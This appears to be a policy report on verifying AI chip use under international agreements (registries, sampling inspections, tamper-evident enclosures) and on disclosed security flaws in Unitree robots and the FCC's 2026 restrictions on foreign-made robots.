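| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Whoever makes or installs the taps |
| Power meters and similar sensors | An estimate of how much computing took place | The sensor's maker, or an operator who wires around it |
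| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A state that employs only loyal people and watches them |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Staff who agree on a story |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's consent | The agency that reports it |

The last three layers need little new technology. Training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a state could give a secret project to a much smaller, carefully vetted group. Baker and colleagues consider the reliability of these layers unclear.

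### A registry that starts at the factory

A registry has to begin at the factory, because chips that aren't recorded there may never be. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the range that AI training needs, so inspectors could realistically monitor all of them.

The wafers go from the factory to other plants for cutting and packaging. There are more of these plants than factories, so Shavit wants secure transport at every step. If wafers or chips go missing, he would hold the most recent holder responsible, which gives each company a reason to count a delivery before accepting it. The registry links a chip's identity to its final owner once the chip is delivered.

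The owner then has to report every resale. Requiring signatures from both seller and buyer would stop either one from inventing a transfer, but two companies under the same government could still sign a false entry together. An owner could also report working chips as broken and keep using them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the flexHEG report, propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

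Besides chips, the proposed registry would include data centres, chip factories and some of the machines that factories use, each subject to random visits. At a factory, inspectors would check that the production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that each registered machine was still on its registered line.

Chips already in use would need a census based on the makers' sales records. Aarne and Petrie expect this to find most of the chips, because a few multinational companies own the vast majority. They concede that governments could pressure companies to falsify their records. Smuggling would also make the census less accurate. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, for example, sales records would place the smuggled servers with Company-1.

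### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't examine millions of chips, so they would rely on random samples. Let *f* be the fraction of items that are bad, and *q* the probability that the test catches a bad item when the inspector examines it. One random check then finds a bad item with probability *qf* and fails to find one with probability 1 − *qf*. The probability that *n* checks find at least one is about

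1 − (1 − *qf*)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection.

| Bad items (*f*) | Test catches a bad item (*q*) | Checks needed (*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always (1) | 59 |
| 5% | Half the time (0.5) | 119 |
| 1% | Always (1) | 299 |
| 1% | Half the time (0.5) | 598 |
| 0.1% | Always (1) | 2,995 |

The size of the store hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. In a store of 2,107 servers, the number in the audit that Sun allegedly staged, finding a problem that affects 1% of the servers would take about 280 checks, compared with 299 in a very large store.

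The quality of the test matters far more. If inspectors only read serial-number labels, and someone has moved genuine labels onto the dummies, *q* is 0. The formula then gives 1 − 1ⁿ, which is 0 for any *n*, so inspectors could read all 2,107 labels without detecting the fraud. If they switched the servers on instead, *q* would be close to 1, and 59 checks would probably expose the fraud even if only one server in twenty were a dummy.

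Shavit applies the same reasoning to a forbidden training run. A run of about 10²⁵ calculations, spread over a year, would occupy about 314 H100s. If the owner has 100,000 of them, *f* is about 0.3%. Each chip saves a hash about once every ten days, so a chip that took part has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a 30-day inspection period, which makes *q* 0.95. A 90% chance of catching the run then requires 771 inspections a year. Among 10 million chips, the same run would require about 77,200.

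He estimates that a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year worldwide. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

That estimate now looks low. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs shipped by NVIDIA in 2023, so the world's stock could pass 10 million within a few years. An inspector who examined 1,000 chips a year would also have to finish about four every working day, leaving little time to search each one carefully for tampering.

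Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished flexHEG devices at the factory and imaging some of those in detail. If a foundry slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one would be sampled would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the tests caught only half the altered devices they examined, the chance of detecting at least one would fall to 39%.

A single altered device would have only a 0.1% chance of being sampled, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling is much better at catching a state that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run.

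### How an insider defeats the sample

The formula assumes that the sample is random and secret. Suppose 5% of a state's chips are bad and an official learns in advance which 59 the inspectors will examine. On average, about three of those will be bad, and the state can pass by replacing only those.

The two sides could choose the sample together. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which serial numbers to check. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The draw should happen on site, immediately before the inspection, so the host has no time to prepare.

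The inspected item also has to be the one the inspectors chose. Shavit would let owners send selected chips to a neutral site if they don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. This protects the owner's secrets, but it is less reliable than inspecting on site because the owner or carrier could swap a chip on the way. Inspectors would need to seal each server before it left and check its device identity key at both ends.

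Dishonest inspectors do more harm than the formula suggests when the same team makes every check. If half of all inspectors ignore what they find, and a different inspector makes each check, *q* falls to 0.5 and 59 checks have a 78% chance of detection. But if one team makes all 59 checks and there is a 50% chance that the host has bribed it, the chance of detection is below 48%, and more checks by that team cannot raise it above 50%. Rotating inspectors from different countries therefore improves detection more than enlarging the sample does.

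A government can also reduce *f* by spreading a forbidden run across several companies, so that each contributes only a few chips. To counter this, Shavit proposes drawing one sample from all the companies together.

### Chips missing from the registry

Random sampling can only select chips that are in the registry. Suppose a state registers 100,000 chips, uses them all legally, and runs 10,000 unregistered chips in a hidden building. Inspectors could examine all 100,000 registered chips without finding a violation.

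Finding the hidden chips requires comparing the registry with the number of chips produced. If the factories made 1 million chips and the registry shows 980,000 in use and 15,000 destroyed, 5,000 are missing. This works only if the production count is right. If a foundry secretly makes an extra batch and leaves it out of both the production count and the registry, the totals still agree. Aarne and Petrie therefore want cameras and foreign representatives inside the factories, as well as the register of chipmaking machines.

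Baker and colleagues suggest that satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits could reveal the building itself. They warn that these could miss an underground or underwater site, and that a state could split the work between many small sites. They regard whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as more useful for finding dispersed sites.

A stronger measure would be to build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. A hidden chip would then become useless when its licence expired, though older chips built without this mechanism would keep working. But Chinese regulators have already accused NVIDIA of hiding this kind of remote shutdown in the H20. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, so that no state could use it alone.

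### Sealing the server

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures enough for verification, because a state that opened thousands of them would risk being caught when inspectors checked a random sample.

A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls and measures its electrical properties. If a drill cuts the mesh, a charged capacitor sends a destructive voltage through the chip. A battery keeps the sensors running when the server has no power.

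Enclosures of this kind already protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products held the highest US government rating for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they don't know how much this would cost per device. The cost is crucial for sampling because a state that can afford to open ten enclosures without leaving a trace may not be able to afford to open 10,000.

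Accelerators are also harder to seal than small security devices. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure, and every opening is a possible way in. Repairs also make sealing harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians regularly have to open enclosures, an attacker can disguise tampering as maintenance. Spare accelerators inside each enclosure would reduce the number of repairs but raise the cost.

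### When a state controls the designer or the foundry

The H20 dispute showed that a chip's maker also controls the evidence about it. If the state under inspection controls the maker, *q* may be close to 0 even when inspectors use destructive imaging.

Petrie and Aarne expect states to try to plant hidden weaknesses in flexHEG itself. A state that helps design the enclosure could leave it vulnerable to a particular laser attack that only that state's engineers know about. Petrie and Aarne think such weaknesses may be very difficult to rule out.

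One option is to use an open design for the guarantee processor, so that both sides can read it and neither has to accept the other's description. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, or designing a new processor together and making each side justify every choice. Baker and colleagues warn that an open security block could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything important.

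Joint manufacture addresses part of this problem. Aarne and Petrie would put representatives of each bloc in the factory and configure its machines to require the international body's permission before making a different design. They would also send finished processors to randomly chosen testing sites and distribute the devices to customers at random, so that a conspirator couldn't count on receiving an altered batch.

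If the two blocs can't work together even to this extent, each could make its own processor to the same specification. Every flexHEG device would contain one of each and would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then fail unless the other bloc had added the same one. This is the strongest protection against a dishonest maker, because it doesn't require anyone to find the backdoor. But either bloc could shut down the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor give a different output. Both would also have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs.

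A factory that generates a chip's secret key can keep a copy and use it to forge the chip's reports. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation as a challenge but don't offer a detailed scheme. In principle, each state could supply a secret random number and the chip could combine them into one key, so that neither state knew the whole key. With some kinds of signature, each state could also check from the public key that the chip had used its number. A hardware Trojan that leaked the finished key would still defeat the scheme.

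Sensors outside the chip avoid relying on its maker. A power meter can show that a data centre used much more electricity than its declared work should need, whatever the chips report. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the total computing estimated from such readings with the total the owner declares. The estimate is imprecise, so a state could hide a small amount of work within the margin of error. Precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

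Network taps reveal more than power meters but are harder to build. The fastest links between GPUs carry so much data that one tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in a fraction of a second, so the taps would have to record only a sample of the traffic. They also can't read traffic on the encrypted links in newer NVIDIA systems without the key.

The inspected state would worry that the sensors were spying on it. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides use, with limits on what each device can transmit. Each side could take apart a random sample of the sensors, and the same calculation with *f* and *q* would then apply to them.

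### What exists and what is still a design

| Component | State of development described in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | In use for nuclear material, and some older seals could be defeated |
| Secure boot and attestation on accelerators | On sale, but unlikely to withstand a determined state |
| Signed records of how a model was trained | A limited open-source version existed |
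| Private tests of another party's model | The UK AI Security Institute had run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined |
| flexHEG using power measurements | A prototype existed |
| flexHEG in the network card | Design only |
| Tamper-responsive enclosures | On sale for small security devices, not yet adapted to AI servers |
| Analysis of network taps and power readings | Unsolved research problems |
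| International chip registry | Proposal only |

In their April 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power readings from outside the accelerator, but they don't report testing it against an attacker. The prototype shows that someone can attach such a sensor to an accelerator, but showing that two hostile states could rely on it would take much more evidence.

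Petrie and Aarne estimate that an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working system for leading accelerators. If the system proved easy to fit to existing hardware, it could be deployed within another two to four years. If it were built into the accelerators themselves, they estimate that protected chips would take about four to eight years to displace unprotected ones in the most advanced AI work, because older chips would remain useful for years. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds.

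## Unitree robots: what independent examination found

Anyone can buy a robot from Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoids, and take it apart, whereas inspectors under a treaty would need another state's permission to open its hardware. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, explains that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The number of flaws they have found is therefore weak evidence that Unitree's robots are less secure than other companies'.

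### The Go1's remote-access service

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre were tinkering with their own Go1 robot dogs when they found a way to access them over the internet. They tested it on each other's robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). They also reverse-engineered the firmware. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* reports that all three versions of the Go1, priced from $2,500 to $8,500, ran the same software and had the same problem.

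Each Go1 contained a program that started with the robot and, if the robot was online, connected it to CloudSail. The Chinese company Zhexi developed CloudSail as a commercial service for reaching machines behind firewalls. Anyone with the right CloudSail key could list the connected robots, watch through their cameras, control them and reach other computers on the same network. Makris and Finisterre obtained a key and counted 1,919 Go1s that had connected. Most had Chinese internet addresses, but some were at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo.

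The official vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) by AHA!, a hackers' group in Austin, Texas, classes the service as "hidden functionality". It tentatively rates the severity at 6.1 out of 10, lower than Axios' description of the flaw as critical suggests.

TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* reproduces the company's reply in full. Unitree called the problem a vulnerability rather than a backdoor. It said that hackers had illegally obtained the key, and that the cloud company was responsible for protecting it. It also said that the service was meant to let customers control the robot remotely, that a Go1 stayed offline unless its owner connected it, and that newer models had never used the service. Unitree changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut down the service five days later.

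The reply doesn't mention an earlier warning. According to AHA!, someone had already told Unitree about a suspected backdoor, over Twitter, in December 2023.

### Backdoor, forgotten tool or carelessness

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the service an intentional breach of national security. But Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether Unitree had planned a surveillance backdoor or whether it was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

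The evidence for a deliberate backdoor is that the CloudSail service started automatically, gave access to cameras and private networks, and appeared in none of the robot's documentation. But Unitree made little effort to hide it. Any owner could open the folder containing the files, and Unitree had a public website for the service with terms of use. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* identifies CloudSail as an ordinary remote-access product. This doesn't settle whether the backdoor was deliberate, because a spy might choose an ordinary product that is easy to explain away.

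More of the evidence fits the explanation that the service was a forgotten support or demonstration tool. Unitree says it used the service to demonstrate remote control to customers. It also says it discontinued the Go1 about two years before the report, yet the service was still running. The researchers also found remnants of an older tunnel program, which suggests that engineers had replaced one tool with another without fully removing the first.

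Carelessness explains how outsiders got in, whatever the service was for. One key opened the whole fleet, the robot's web page required no login, and the robots shipped with the same default password. The service was therefore most likely an unfinished remote-control product that Unitree ran carelessly and then neglected. Unitree, Zhexi or a government could still have used it to spy.

CloudSail's connection logs would be the best evidence of what happened. Records of Unitree's staff opening cameras on robots whose owners hadn't asked for help, especially at foreign universities, would point to surveillance. Sessions that matched customers' requests would point to a support tool, and an almost empty log would point to an abandoned one. Unitree's design documents from 2021 would show what the engineers intended, and its internal messages after the 2023 warning would show whether managers knew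 the service was still running. Both companies could edit their records, so an investigator should compare them with the universities' firewall logs.

### The Bluetooth flaw

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a Unitree robot on Wi-Fi. The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share firmware, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

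The researchers, with Konstantin Severov, worked from the robots' firmware and tested a range of versions for the Go2 and G1. They found that every robot protected the connection with the same built-in keys. Someone within Bluetooth range could take full control, and a compromised robot could then infect others nearby. Their published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could install persistent software and block later updates. He was particularly concerned about a Go2 that Nottinghamshire police were testing in England.

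Unitree had about four months' notice before the researchers published the vulnerability on 20 September. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) dates the first contact to 14 May and records that Unitree said on 20 July that a fix might take years. The company then stopped responding to the researchers. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates hadn't fixed the vulnerability.

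### The G1 study

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the third examination, studied a single G1 in more depth. Mayoral-Vilches opened the robot's chest, identified its chips, copied its files and analysed its main control program. He also recorded what two of its programs sent to outside servers over ten minutes on 9 September, capturing the data before the robot encrypted it.

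Every 300 seconds, the G1 sent the servers its battery voltages and temperatures, its tilt and heading, the state of its joints, and a list of running programs. Mayoral-Vilches located the servers in China and found no notice to the owner, no request for consent and no way to opt out.

The evidence that the robot also sent sound and pictures is much weaker. The study's summary lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) write in the shorter *Cybersecurity AI* that their limited inspection couldn't confirm this. The robot had microphones, a depth camera and video-streaming software, so it was capable of sending both.

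The study's figures are also evidence against continuous video. It reports that 187,378 bytes went to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second. That is enough for about a minute and a half of compressed speech, but far too little for a video feed. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, which would have produced about 77 megabytes over the same period, some 400 times more. The higher rate may be the connection's capacity rather than its actual traffic.

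Unitree replied that its robots are offline by default and that owners have to authorise an internet connection, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). It said that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. The robot's settings do contain one server address for China and another for the rest of the world, but this doesn't show where either server is. Most owners also wouldn't expect "health status" to include joint positions and heading.

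The study is more favourable to Unitree's security than the news coverage was. Mayoral-Vilches calls the G1's design probably the most elaborate he has seen in a commercial robot. But he found no dedicated hardware for protecting keys and no way for the robot to attest to which programs it is running. Every program on the robot could read a private key used to contact Unitree's servers. His comparison table lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, but the study reports an encryption key that is the same in every G1.

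These three investigations overlap. Makris and Finisterre co-wrote the shorter G1 paper, so it isn't independent confirmation of their Bluetooth finding. Alias Robotics develops the AI security tool that Mayoral-Vilches ran on the robot, so his conclusion that only such tools can defend against attacks by similar ones deserves more caution than the measurements.

### Findings from 2026

Researchers found more problems in 2026. In February, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* reported that someone could alter a firmware update and a Unitree robot would still accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model then on sale, but nobody had publicly shown how to install an altered update on a robot without its owner knowing. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* reports that several versions of the Go2's firmware don't check who is sending messages over DDS, which the robot's programs use to communicate.

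In May, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described an investigation by Benn Jordan. Jordan showed that a robot dog's Wi-Fi settings could again be used to run unauthorised commands.

On 27 August the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two new ways to take over the G1 EDU, one of which starts over Bluetooth. He reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also showed one robot infecting another, though only with two robots in the same room. The newer firmware required a key specific to each robot, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to someone who didn't own the robot. Unitree fixed this in July, before Laflamme published.

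It is less clear whether owners can get the remaining fixes. Laflamme says Unitree has prepared patches for most of the problems, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm a firmware version that contains them. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”*, a weak source, reports that Unitree has released initial updates and paid Laflamme $5,000. If true, the reward would be a clear improvement on 2025, when the company stopped answering. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) says nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other models.

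Other makers' robots have similar security flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a round-up from 4 December, describes Shark robot vacuums that could send commands to one another and a military-style robot dog with an open administration page. It also mentions a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which can be attacked without touching the machine. Only some of the flaws in the round-up have fixes.

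### Why proof of origin would not have helped

A certificate stating that Unitree made a Go1 in China would have been correct but would not have revealed the remote-access service, which Unitree installed itself. The shared Bluetooth keys and the G1's status reports were also part of the genuine product. Governments that restrict robots by country of manufacture need proof of origin, but that proof does not show what a robot does in operation.

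An integrity check would also have passed, because the maker's reference values would have matched the faulty firmware. A careful buyer might have learnt more from a software bill of materials. If it had listed CloudSail's program and its supplier, the buyer could have asked why a robot dog needed that program. But the buyer would still have had to rely on Unitree to list every component.

### What a robot's change history has to cover

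Because proof of origin describes a robot at only one moment, the robot also needs a record of later changes. Much of what can change is outside its main computer.

| Part | What the history should record | What it can usually prove about itself today |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Replaced boards, start-up settings, installed programs | Signed measurements, if the maker included a protected key and measured start-up |
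| Motor controllers | Each board, its firmware, and its force and speed limits | An unsigned serial number and version |
| Safety controller | Emergency-stop settings, limits, who approved a change | Sometimes a checksum of its settings, without a signature |
| Sensors | Replacements, mounting position, every calibration | A serial number and plausible readings |
| Radios | Module, firmware, paired devices, known networks | Very little beyond an address that someone can copy |
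| Cloud permissions | Who can watch, command or update the robot | Nothing, because the vendor's server holds them |
| Updates | Hash, signer, installer and date | The hash of the installed file, through the main computer |
| Learned control policy | Model file, version, adjustments made on the robot | The hash of the file, through the main computer |

When Unitree changed the CloudSail key in March 2025, it changed who could control every connected Go1 without altering any files on the robots, so a hash of a robot's software would have been the same before and after. To record cloud permissions, the owner needs a dated export from the vendor that lists every account and service with access, ideally signed so that the vendor can't replace it later without detection.

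A camera remounted at a slightly different angle needs new calibration values, and the old ones should stay in the history so that an investigator can see when the robot's view changed. The same applies to a learned control policy that adjusts itself during use. Its hash will change for legitimate reasons, so the record has to include the reason for each new version.

### Which parts can attest themselves

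In most robots, only the main computer could attest itself today as a server does. The processor in the G1's main computer supports secure boot and a trusted execution environment, but Mayoral-Vilches found the public documentation incomplete and saw no attestation of the running programs. An attestation report from the G1 signed with the readable key he found would show little, because any program on the robot could have signed it.

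Many robots use the Robot Operating System, ROS 2, to connect their programs. The ROS 2 documentation describes security tools called SROS 2, which give programs their own keys and certificates. A signed permissions file lists which messages each program may send or receive, and the messaging layer, DDS, encrypts the messages and rejects senders without a valid certificate. These tools are off by default, and a permissive setting lets programs without credentials run unprotected.

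SROS 2 would address the kind of gap reported in the Go2, but it doesn't check the sender's firmware, so it isn't attestation. A technician who copies the robot's disk may also copy the keys. The G1's version of ROS 2 had been out of support since May 2023, so even a perfect measurement would only have confirmed that the robot was running outdated software.

Motor controllers and sensors are harder to verify because they usually communicate with the main computer over internal wiring and have no secret key of their own. The main computer can sign a statement that the left knee reported firmware version 3.2, but that report could be false. Safety controllers on some industrial arms, including those from Universal Robots, display a checksum that changes when someone edits the safety settings. This helps catch mistakes and careless insiders, but altered firmware could display the old checksum.

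Makers could put a small security chip on each motor controller so that the controller could answer a fresh challenge and report a signed measurement. This would make every joint more expensive. It would also let makers reject parts they hadn't approved, which might stop owners from using independent repairers.

### A technician replaces a joint controller

Suppose a warehouse owns a four-legged inspection robot whose main computer can attest itself but whose joint controllers can't. The controller in the left rear knee fails, and a dealer's technician opens the leg, fits a new board, loads firmware, sets the joint's zero position and takes the robot for a test walk.

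| Item | What the technician logs | What the owner can check remotely | What needs physical inspection | What the technician could conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old board | Serial number, fault, disposal | Whether its number has disappeared from the robot's reports | The removed board | That it still worked, or that someone sold it |
| New board | Serial number, supplier, delivery note | The model and number it reports | Markings, solder, added components | A used or counterfeit board with a copied number |
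| Firmware | Version and hash of the file | The version the board reports | The board's memory, if the maker allows it to be read | Altered firmware that reports the expected version |
| Calibration | Old and new zero position, force limits | Position, current and temperature during a set walk | The joint's true angle, measured with a gauge | A small error or a raised limit |
| Rest of the robot | Times of opening and closing, seal numbers | Fresh measurements from the main computer | Seals, cables, extra devices | A device on the internal wiring |
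| Remote access | The service account used | The vendor's list of accounts | Nothing useful | A second account, if the vendor's list omits it |

The remote checks would catch an honest mistake fairly well. If the technician sets the knee's zero position two degrees off, a foot 25 cm below the knee moves by about 9 mm. The owner could have the robot repeat a walk it did before the fault and compare the two recordings. But the robot may compensate for a small error, and altered firmware could report the angle the owner expects.

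The same technician chooses the board, installs the firmware, measures the result and writes the log. The February 2026 update flaw is more serious during servicing, because the owner has requested the work and expects the software to change, so the technician doesn't need to hide the installation of an altered update.

A repair log that starts when the technician opens the case would miss changes made over Bluetooth, so the log should cover the whole time the technician has the robot.

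Splitting the job makes falsification harder. The owner can order the board directly, download the firmware hash from the maker and have a second person run the test walk. The technician should hand over the removed board, because a spare missing from the cupboard doesn't prove what was in the robot. For a robot in a sensitive building, the owner could occasionally send a newly fitted board to another laboratory, without the technician knowing in advance which boards would be chosen.

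## The FCC's 2026 robot restrictions: proving where a robot was made

The US government has responded to insecure robots mainly by restricting where new ones can come from. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put a broad class of foreign-made mobile robots on its Covered List, under the name "advanced robotic devices". The list contains communications equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and the FCC can't authorise anything on the list.

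A group of agencies convened by the White House, not the FCC, made the security judgment. It sent the FCC a National Security Determination the day before, and the FCC (2026) concluded in its notice that the law then required it to list the robots.

### Which robots the listing covers

A robot has to meet all of these conditions, as set out in K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026):

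- It is a mobile machine that can travel, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a person, following commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation.

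Bluetooth counts as a network connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*, and the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums meet the definition. The software includes AI model weights and can run on the robot or a remote server.

The definition excludes connected vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial arms. Drones have their own entry on the list. The exclusion of industrial arms is harder to justify on security grounds, since a fixed arm can have the same network connection as a robot dog. The think tank FDD (2025) urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise imports of industrial robots because of their vulnerabilities and the dependence they create.

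### Robots already on the market

The listing applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people can keep using robots they own, and shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised. A Unitree model with a known flaw can therefore stay on sale if the FCC authorised it before 28 July. The listing also does not affect purchases by the federal government.

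Companies need to check each model's authorisation. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) warns that a robot already in a warehouse on that date gets no protection if its authorisation had not yet been granted.

FCC rules from December 2025 would have stopped makers from sending even security patches to the authorised models. The FCC waived this restriction on the day of the listing, so owners can receive software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver does not cover hardware changes, which could prevent makers from improving the security of some robots. For example, Unitree's G1 humanoid has no dedicated hardware for protecting its keys, and the waiver would not allow Unitree to add a security chip to an authorised foreign-made model.

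### The security evidence

The determination cites three cases, according to K&L Gates. In the first, in early 2026, a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, including their cameras, microphones and room maps. The other two are the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots and a possible pre-installed backdoor in robot dogs, reported in April 2025.

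These cases are good evidence that a networked robot can let a stranger into a building, but much weaker evidence that the place of manufacture is the cause. The faults lay in software, shared keys and cloud services, and a US company could make the same mistakes. To show that foreign robots are worse, somebody would have to examine comparable American ones in the same depth.

Some critics see the listing as "market protectionism", according to IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*. China has more generally defended its technological advances as an opportunity for the world and not a threat, according to Associated Press' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). 蒋, 熊 and 叶 (2026), in *准入式贸易管控*, write that China's commerce ministry also took a series of countermeasures against the FCC's actions.

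The charge of protectionism is partly credible because the listing treats a robot from Germany or Japan the same as one from China. A Morningstar analyst told the Associated Press that the restriction shields US developers from price competition but won't slow China's humanoid industry much. But the security cases are real, so the listing was probably motivated by both security and protectionism.

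### How the rule decides where a robot was made

A robot escapes the listing if it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which the US government wrote for its own purchasing. The test has two parts. Someone must manufacture the robot in the United States, and its domestic components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. If *D* is the cost of the domestic components and *F* the cost of the foreign ones, the second part is

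*D* / (*D* + *F*) > 0.65.

The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. K&L Gates gives 70% for that year, but Sidley cites the regulation itself for the higher figure.

Federal buyers waive the cost test for most ordinary commercial goods, but the FCC says in its published answers to questions that the test applies to robots. Under the purchasing rules, the test covers only parts that go directly into the finished product, so if a US factory builds a joint from Chinese motors and gears, the whole joint can count as American.

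Design and software don't count in this test. A robot would pass if a US factory built it mostly from US components, even if a Chinese company designed it, wrote its firmware and ran its cloud service, while a robot designed in California and built in Shenzhen would fail. The FCC's earlier listing of routers was stricter. It covered any router with a major stage of production abroad, and design counted as one of those stages.

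### A robot with Chinese joints and a Taiwanese computer

Suppose a company assembles a four-legged inspection robot in Ohio. The prices below are invented.

| Components | Made in | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve powered joints | China | $4,200 | 35% |
| Computer module | Taiwan | $1,200 | 10% |
| Frame, battery, cameras and other parts | United States | $6,600 | 55% |

The robot counts as foreign-produced because its domestic share is only 55%. The Taiwanese module counts against the robot just as a Chinese one would, since the rule doesn't count parts from allies as domestic. Replacing the module with a US-made one at the same price would raise the domestic share to exactly 65%, which still fails because the share has to exceed 65%.

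Replacing six of the joints instead would bring the share to 72.5%, so the robot would pass until the end of 2028 with six Chinese joints still in its legs.

The company could also pass without replacing any parts if it paid more for its American ones. With $5,400 of foreign components, the US parts would need to cost more than about $10,029. The test weighs parts by price rather than function, so a $20 foreign radio barely affects the result even though it may be the easiest way for an attacker to get into the robot.

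| Question | Document that would answer it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone manufacture the robot in the United States? | Factory work records, import records for parts | The robot maker, by importing nearly finished robots and recording the last steps as manufacture |
| Where does each component come from? | Suppliers' certificates of origin, customs declarations | A supplier or distributor, by relabelling Chinese joints |
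| What did each component cost? | Bill of materials, invoices, payment records | Purchasing staff or a friendly supplier, by shifting cost from foreign parts to US ones |
| Is the robot outside the listing? | The company's certification to the FCC | The person who signs it |

A false invoice that understates the price of the Chinese joints reduces both their share of the robot's cost and the import duty on them. The customs record may therefore agree with the company's calculation, so an auditor would do better to compare the price with what other customers pay for the same joint.

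The company normally supplies only the certification when it applies for authorisation. Laboratories test a device's radio emissions, but these tests don't reveal where it was built. An inspector could open the robot, look for known Chinese joints and compare the parts with the bill of materials. A device identity key might prove who made the computer module, but not which country it was made in.

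The FCC has proposed requiring applicants to disclose hardware and software bills of materials. It has also adopted a rule against authorising devices that contain "logic-bearing" parts from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei. Unitree is not named on the 28 July version of the list, so this rule would not by itself keep its joint controllers out of an American robot.

### Approval from the Defense Department

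A company whose robot counts as foreign can ask the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, for a Conditional Approval, but it must apply by 1 January 2028. The application covers what the origin test leaves out, including where the robot's design and software come from. According to Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered List*, the required contents include ownership, the supply chain and a plan to move production to the United States.

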